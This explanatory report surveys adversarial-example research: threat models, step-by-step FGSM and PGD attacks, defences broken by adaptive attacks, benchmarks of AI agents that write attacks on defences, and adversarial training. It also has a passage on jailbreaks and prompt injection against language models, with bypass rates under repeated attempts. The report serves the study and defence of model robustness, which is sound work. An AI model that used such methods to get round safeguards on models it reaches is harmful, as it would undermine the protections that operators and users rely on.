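# How adversarial-example research feeds into robust, verifiable and accountable AI systems

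## What an adversarial example is, and what robust, verifiable and accountable mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, shows a photograph of a sloth that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. A second photograph looks the same to a person, and no pixel differs from the first by more than 0.0078, about two brightness steps out of 255. The classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

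Other kinds of input can be adversarial too. Spammers reword emails to get them past filters, malware authors add harmless content to infected files, and chatbot users write prompts that get round the safety rules. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of this research, describes a recent shift from faint changes to pixels towards prompt-writing attacks on large language models.

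People who study adversarial examples often hope their work will make AI systems robust, verifiable and accountable. Robustness is a property of a model, verifiability is a property of a claim about the model, and accountability is a relation between people, so evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

### Where the idea came from

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters that began in 2004, ten years before the research on deep neural networks with which accounts often begin. Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past a linear filter, which adds up a weighted score, and leave the message readable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) developed a general search procedure and used it to get malicious PDF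 files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the label, and a fair share of the altered images also fooled networks they had trained separately on other data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation and, with it, a way to produce such inputs in a single step.

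### Threat models, budgets and distances

An attacker who is allowed to change anything can always get a different answer. If the attacker repaints a stop sign as a yield sign, the classifier should output "yield". Researchers therefore start by defining a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim that a model resists attack is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

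An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious file as benign.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. At one extreme, an attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and internals. At the other, an attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing, for a reason cryptographers have accepted since the nineteenth century: a defence that depends on a secret design fails when the secret gets out. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but not necessarily the other way round. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker usually knows what the system is for, and so roughly what data its makers trained it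 on. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models and adds computing effort to the list of things to state. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), uses similar headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

Most of this research limits the distance between the original input, x, and the altered one, x′. The attacker may use any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Two distance measures are common. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than 8 steps out of 255. The Euclidean length, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

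The choice between Euclidean distance and the maximum norm matters. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white has almost the same Euclidean length, 1.73, but in the maximum norm it is a change of 1, the largest possible. A model can resist one kind of change and fail on the other. For that reason, Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone trying to break a defence must use the distance measure and stay within the budget that its designers stated.

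Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the emphasis on small changes. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to some original, and they call most published contests between attackers and defenders toy games that relate to no specific security concern. In one of their examples, a pirate gets a stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, changes that viewers notice but do not mind.

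Carlini and colleagues (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers) concede much of this. They write that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness in realistic settings, but that a model without the first will almost certainly lack the second. The argument is sound where a real attacker can make at least the small changes, but weaker where the attacker cannot set individual pixels, as with a road sign that reaches the model through a camera. Even then, an attack can still succeed. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) cites work by Kurakin and colleagues in which physical alterations still misled the classifier after a camera had recorded them.

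### Two attacks

The standard attacks use the same gradient method as training. A training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct answer. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

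The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once. Here θ denotes the weights, y the correct label and L the loss.

1. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to the input x.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
3. Set x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image.

Taking the sign of the loss gradient changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, which is the best an attacker can do under the maximum norm if the loss is close to linear.

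Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the field's reference attack.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and clip to the valid range.
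4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising.
5. Start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors already had such a projection step. Mądry and colleagues tested how thorough this kind of search is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that their runs could not rule out isolated inputs with much higher loss.

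### Why a faint change can move the output so far

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small picture by a weight, adds up the results and calls the picture a cat if the total is above zero. Let every weight have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker now shifts each value by 8/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each shift moves the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. All of them push the same way, so the total moves by

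3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8.

Reversing the signs lowers the score by the same amount. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a fall from +2.4 to −2.4 lowers the probability of "cat" from 92% to 8%.

Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.09, roughly a fiftieth as much as the aligned change, because shifts in random directions mostly cancel. In general, the aligned change moves the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the shift to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Since ε stays fixed as n grows, an attacker can move the score further on a larger picture.

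Experimental results match the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The one-step attack is exact for this type of model, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. In earlier experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on similar digits, targeted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

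Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear around a given input for the same addition to work. Their attack made one such network misclassify 89.4% of digits, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step, is the stronger attack, so the network's nonlinearity evidently matters too.

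### Robust

A model is robust to the extent that its behaviour holds under attack. Since this depends on the threat model, researchers usually report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the model still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. Another measure is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error.

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to either, because it averages over inputs that were not chosen for their difficulty. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so attacks are useful even to engineers who don't expect anyone to attack their system.

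Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness in this sense as a property of the model, safety as a property of the whole system, and governance as a property of the organisation. A model can fail without making the system unsafe. For example, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot altered a picture of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a yield sign, but they note that the altered sign endangers a car only if the car lacks fail-safes, such as a map of known stop signs.

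### Verifiable

A claim about a system's behaviour is verifiable if someone other than the person making it can check it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. They distinguish this from formal verification, which proves by computation that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a set. Such a proof is one way to check a claim; test results, development logs and outside audits are others, though they seldom give certainty.

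Specifying a threat model and a perturbation budget helps verification even before anyone has built a better model, because it replaces a claim too vague to check, such as "our classifier is secure", with a specific one. For example, a single counterexample would refute the claim that "no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the label of this image", provided outsiders have enough access to look for one.

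"Certification" has two meanings here. In the technical literature, a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output for one input does not change within a stated distance of that input. Product certification is a finding by an authority or assessor that a product meets set requirements. Brundage and colleagues describe how product certification often works in fields such as nuclear power. The developer submits an assurance case, a documented argument with evidence for a top-level claim such as the safety of a plant, and the regulator grants a certificate of safety only if it finds the argument satisfactory. A mathematical certificate could be one piece of evidence in such a case but hardly the whole case, because guarantees for ten thousand test images leave open whether the stated distance matches any real danger and how a car using the model acts on the label.

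### Accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens, a public administration scholar, complained that the word had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and his definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is close to "good conduct".

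Under this definition, publishing information is not enough, because it does not necessarily put the information before a particular body that will examine it. The obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as in Bovens's example of voluntary audits. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can get a wrong put right. The consequences need not come from the forum itself or follow in every case, but they must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from providing information at one's own discretion.

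Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. A neural network cannot fill that role, so an "accountable AI system" can only be shorthand for a system whose developers, sellers or operators have to answer for it. A research paper that shows how to break a company's classifier informs the public and may embarrass the company, but it does not settle whether the company must explain itself to anyone.

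### The claim as a chain

The hope is that adversarial examples lead to robust, verifiable and accountable AI systems through a series of steps. Someone attacks a model and reveals a flaw, and researchers measure how common and severe it is. Developers then change the model's design or its training, for instance by training on attacked inputs (adversarial training). They or others test the change or prove that it works. A rule then makes that standard of robustness compulsory, and if a system still fails, someone has to account for the failure.

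In 2013, Biggio and colleagues were already urging designers to find weaknesses before attackers do, measure the damage and devise countermeasures where the damage is large. Kohli and colleagues restated this in 2019 as a programme for deep learning that combines adversarial testing, robust training and formal verification. They also widened the idea of a flaw to include failures that occur without a malicious attacker. For example, they tested software agents that found their way through mazes as well as people do on average. A deliberate search for hard cases turned up surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal.

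Brundage and colleagues objected that AI companies had adopted ethics principles that nobody outside could check or enforce. They proposed that companies make verifiable claims "to which developers can be held accountable". They recommended outside audits, exercises in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems, and rewards for people who report flaws. They warned that being able to verify claims would not be enough by itself, because not every important claim can be verified and because governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

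No step in the chain guarantees the next. A company can measure a flaw and still release the product, and a regulator can require a test against changes that no real attacker would make.

The different steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. An experiment can establish that a flaw exists, or that one model withstands a given attack better than another does, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain that a tester who finds n failures knows that there are at least n, whereas a security guarantee requires knowing that there are at most n. A proof can supply that upper limit, but only for the inputs and distances in its statement. Records from deployed systems can show that people really use such attacks and that harm followed, but only in cases that somebody noticed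 and reported. Laws, standards and audit reports are good evidence of what a developer must do or has promised to do. Experiments, proofs and field records are needed to show whether the developer did it and whether the system became any harder to fool.

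## Experiments that broke published defences and changed how robustness is tested

Researchers began publishing defences soon after they showed how easily image classifiers fail. In most papers, they modified a classifier, ran a standard attack on it and reported that the attack now mostly failed. From 2016 onwards, other researchers attacked these defences with methods fitted to each one. They broke nearly all of them, usually because adversarial examples remained that the original test had been too weak to find.

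### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defences that seemed to work. It changes the last stage of a classifier. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

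The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Defensive distillation has four steps.

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, so that a picture labelled "seven" might now carry the label "80% seven, 20% one".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these soft labels, again at T = 100.
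4. Put the second network to use at T = 1.

Defensive distillation trained a network on soft labels in the hope that this would stop it from fitting its training images too closely and so remove its blind spots. On one network, it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation had shrunk the gradients the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰, which they believed explained the gain. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

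The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got 96.4% of handwritten digits classified as whatever digit they chose, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a longer paper that August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built new attacks for three distance measures: the maximum norm, Euclidean distance and the number of pixels changed. Each attack looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen label, and uses the logits instead of the probabilities. All three succeeded on every image tested, both digits and small colour photographs, and the distilled networks were barely harder to attack than ordinary ones.

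### How a hidden gradient makes a weak model look strong

Papernot and colleagues' test failed because of the tiny gradients, which they had read as a sign of strength. A network trained at T = 100 and then run at T = 1 produces logits about a hundred times too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

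1. In an ordinary network, suppose the correct class leads by 5. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.7%. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it is small but usable.
2. In the distilled network the lead becomes 500, and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has no number between zero and roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability, and the gradient with it, to zero.
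3. An attack that follows the gradient now has no direction to move in. It stops where it started and hands back an image that the network still gets right.
4. The evaluator counts that image as one the defence has protected.

Multiplying all the logits by a hundred does not change which is largest, so an altered image that changed the label before still changes it afterwards. An attacker who divides the logits by 100 before the softmax gets a usable gradient back. Carlini and Wagner found that this made the attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. It did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and they wrote that they could not explain why. They also avoided using the distilled network's gradients by building adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these fooled the distilled one too.

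### Seven of nine defences at one conference

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, programs that try to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defence of that time had been tested against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combinations of weak defences were hardly more robust than their separate parts, and that attacks designed against the combinations defeated them with little distortion.

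*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading machine learning venue, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design left attackers without a useful gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, within the threat model that each defence's designers had stated.

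The paper describes three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient, and a way round each.

- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces that step with a smooth approximation. Since compression leaves a picture nearly unchanged, it is enough to pretend that the step did nothing.
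- Some are random, for example because they resize each picture by a random amount. The gradient from one random draw misleads, so the attacker averages over many. For one defence, ten draws per step were enough.
- Some feed the output of a computation back into it many times over, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up along the way. Here the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, or again uses an approximation.

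The table compares the accuracy under attack that several defence designers had reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in a thousand categories.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
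| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing pictures or rebuilding them from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves each picture towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing considered an attack over many more random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The combination kept 30% accuracy, while adversarial training alone, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. The combined model had trained on a weak attack and so had learned to resist only that attack.

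The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's robustness below the level its designers had claimed.

### Warning signs

Hidden gradients leave traces in an evaluator's results, and Athalye and colleagues list five.

- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
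- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

All five are anomalies of the same kind. An attacker with more steps, more knowledge or more room to change the input should do at least as well as one with less. If it does worse, the attack is malfunctioning. Some defence papers had already published evidence of this. For example, the paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another model.

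A defence can pass all five checks and still have obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

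Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while proving the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed. A defence may withstand testing only because the attacker made a mistake.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

Designers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether this had made defences stronger, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences. They took only one of any two that shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, and they reported every defence they had selected. They circumvented all thirteen, and for most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model without the defence.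 Before publishing, they contacted the designers of all thirteen. All but one team replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

All thirteen defences failed, which shows that good intentions about testing were not enough, even in papers that had passed expert review. The sample favoured variety, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general.

The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many designers had borrowed an attack that had broken some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had added so many terms to the attack's loss function that it became hard to optimise. A subtler mistake was to choose a loss whose maximum could be an image the model still classified correctly.

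An indirect attack broke detectors of adversarial inputs. The attacker picks an ordinary picture from another class and alters the input until it produces matching internal activity in the network. A detector that relies on this activity then has little basis for telling the altered input from an ordinary one. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, with the stated aim of disrupting the gradient. Several papers claimed that combining their method with adversarial training gave more robustness than either alone, but many such combinations, including the one with thermometer encoding, turned out to be less robust than adversarial training by itself.

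Tramèr and colleagues claimed only that the published evaluations did not support the published robustness figures, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

### Checklists, a standard attack and a public ranking

These experiments changed testing practice more clearly than they changed the models. At the 2018 conference, four of the nine defences had complete source code available. In the 2020 study, all thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request. Athalye and colleagues had asked designers to make specific, testable claims, and recommended counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack tried. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images, reporting either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, while counting image by image gives 0%.

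In 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for evaluators. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checklist includes testing each defence at several attack budgets and with attacks adapted to it.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, relies less on the designer's skill and honesty than a checklist does, because it has no settings to adjust. It runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by a hundred leaves that ratio unchanged, so scaling up the logits, which had protected distilled networks, no longer works. The third attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth needs no gradient.

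RobustBench, a later public ranking, runs AutoAttack on submitted models and lists them by robust accuracy. It has separate tables for changes measured by maximum norm and by Euclidean distance, each with a fixed limit on the size of the change, so newcomers can compare defences without relying on each designer's own test. AutoAttack has become the usual minimum test for a new defence.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, cannot replace an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and a designer who knows AutoAttack's four attacks in advance can build a defence that happens to stop them. Scionis and colleagues add that AutoAttack's results do not show how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

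### Robustness as a curve

Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how a model behaves at other budgets. Scionis and colleagues cover the whole range by searching for the smallest change that causes an error on each test image. They then plot, for every budget ε, the share of images for which that change is larger than ε. Evaluation guides had long recommended such curves, but the public rankings still use a single budget.

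They drew curves for thirty published models, twenty on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, using a thousand images for each. When they recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at different Euclidean budgets, seventeen of the twenty CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under the maximum norm, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under the maximum norm, which it had been trained against, fell into the bottom half under each of three other distance measures. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a smaller comparison of three models, likewise found that robustness at one budget did not carry over to others.

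The new test is a fixed set of attacks that the researchers chose by trial on seventeen of the models and then checked on the other thirteen. At the standard Euclidean budget, it lowered the accuracy of those thirteen by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. At the standard maximum-norm budget, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. These small differences are encouraging because they suggest that the estimates have settled for these models, nearly all of which were adversarially trained. In 2018, a better attack could wipe out a claimed robust accuracy of 60%.

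That reassurance covers only attacks of the same family. All the attacks in the new set use white-box gradients, and Scionis and colleagues say the set does not faithfully test defences that hide their gradients. The curve can also overstate robustness, because a search may miss the smallest successful change. Further searching can only lower the curve, since a search cannot report a change smaller than the smallest that works. Scionis and colleagues therefore save effort by rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000. The comparison holds for this set of attacks, though an attack outside the set might lower the older model's curve further.

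### Can software find the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that claim with language models that write and run code. They gave the models the code of published defences and asked for images that would fool the defended classifiers.

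To collect the defences, the researchers started with 612,495 papers posted over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 on related subjects, and a language model cut those to 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then read these by hand and kept 211 that were clearly defences, differed from one another and had public code. They could not get most of this code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers, fewer than a quarter of the 211, which suggests that many published robustness claims may be hard to verify independently.

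*AutoAdvExBench* combines these 51 defences with 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contain the same kinds of defence rewritten to be short and clear. An attack counted as successful if it cut a classifier's accuracy to below half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the final version, presented at a 2025 conference, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but scored 13% and 30% on the real defences.

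An earlier version of the study shows where the agents got stuck. It split the work into four stages, and its best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 implementations:

- It ran the defended classifier correctly on an image in 31 cases.
- It obtained a gradient in 22.
- It made a one-step attack work in 13.
- It made a many-step attack work in 11.

The agents failed most often before they had begun an attack. Real research code surrounds the weak point with a thousand irrelevant lines and often processes images in ways that are hard to convert into the form an attack needs. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. At later stages, the obstacle was the familiar problem of hidden gradients, which the agents never correctly worked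 out how to repair.

The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack in their benchmark does not conclusively refute a defence, since some of their set-ups simplified the original.

The online results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, so 37% probably understates what current agents could do. *Claudini* (2026) describes a related task in which language-model agents devised white-box attacks on language models, and these outperformed more than thirty existing human-designed methods. The verdict of 2020 still looks right for a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but it looks much less certain for an agent that can read a defence's code and revise its attack.

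### Why language models are harder to test

Attacks on image classifiers gave researchers an unusually well-defined problem. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a set amount, and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problem is much less well defined for language models, and that another decade of work may therefore bring little real progress.

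Researchers have no agreed limit on how far an attack on a language model may change the input. Any text might draw out a forbidden answer, so they usually let the attacker write anything, which makes it unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a model may repeat a harmful sentence when a user asks it to, but that exposes no interesting weakness. Attacks are also harder to find because text comes in discrete units that an attacker cannot change by small amounts, so gradients help less. In early 2025, people writing prompts by hand still did better than automatic methods.

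It can also be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded. Two people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and someone without training can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. An attack may also work on the judge as well as the model. A defence could even use the same judge as a filter and block every answer the judge flags, which would earn it a perfect score even if harmful answers got through. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, despite being useless.

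Companies also keep many of the leading models closed and update them without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first. Only the company and those it gives access can run white-box attacks on these models, and every result about hidden gradients depended on such attacks.

Published defences are still being broken. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports bypassing twelve recent language-model defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers for most of these defences had reported rates near zero.

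The number of attempts can partly substitute for a perturbation budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. The rate of getting through the model's safeguards was 4.7% with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would rise to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some targets evidently hold out against repeated attempts. Still, the single-attempt rate alone is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, much as accuracy at one small perturbation budget is a poor guide to an image classifier's robustness.

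Rando and colleagues also present the views of researchers who are less pessimistic than they are. Some think the work has become messier because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones. Others think that stopping a model from ever doing one particular thing may be simpler than making it classify every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that a demonstrated attack on a real system is worth publishing even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific progress, they would go back to narrow, formally stated problems, though they admit that ten years of work has not solved even the narrowest of these, small changes to pixels.

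## Experiments on training models with attacks

Adversarial training is the one defence that largely kept its claimed robustness when other researchers attacked it. The developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to answer correctly on the attacked inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, this has raised robust accuracy from 44% in 2018 to about 74%. The method takes more computing time, lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures, and protects best against the attacks used in training.

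### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that worst change. Training alternates between the two.

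1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with k steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random start. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but with the attacked images in place of the originals.
4. Go on to the next batch and attack it afresh, because the update has changed which alterations fool the model.

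Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed training data. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

Each attack step needs one gradient computation and the weight update needs another, so training with k attack steps takes roughly k + 1 times the gradient work of ordinary training, or eight times for k = 7. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count compute more precisely, using one forward pass through the network as the unit. An ordinary training step takes about three units, while an attack step takes only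 two because it needs the gradient for the image and not for the weights. Their own recipe, with ten attack steps and a more elaborate loss, takes 27 units, nine times as much as ordinary training.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. Small networks could be trained normally, but when trained against PGD they gave every picture the same label. This is probably because a boundary that keeps its distance from every training picture has to be more complex than one that only separates them, and so requires a larger network.

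### Faults and repairs

Early adversarial training used one-step attacks, which take little compute. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to the large photographs of ImageNet and found that some models did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its change, and the models had learned to infer the label from that change. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect when attacks could make larger changes, and the affected networks had no resistance to PGD. Random starts and many steps make the attacks too varied for a model to memorise in this way.

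Another fault lies in the objective, which scores only attacked pictures and so gives the developer no way to choose between ordinary and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of pictures the model gets wrong unaltered. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

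min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

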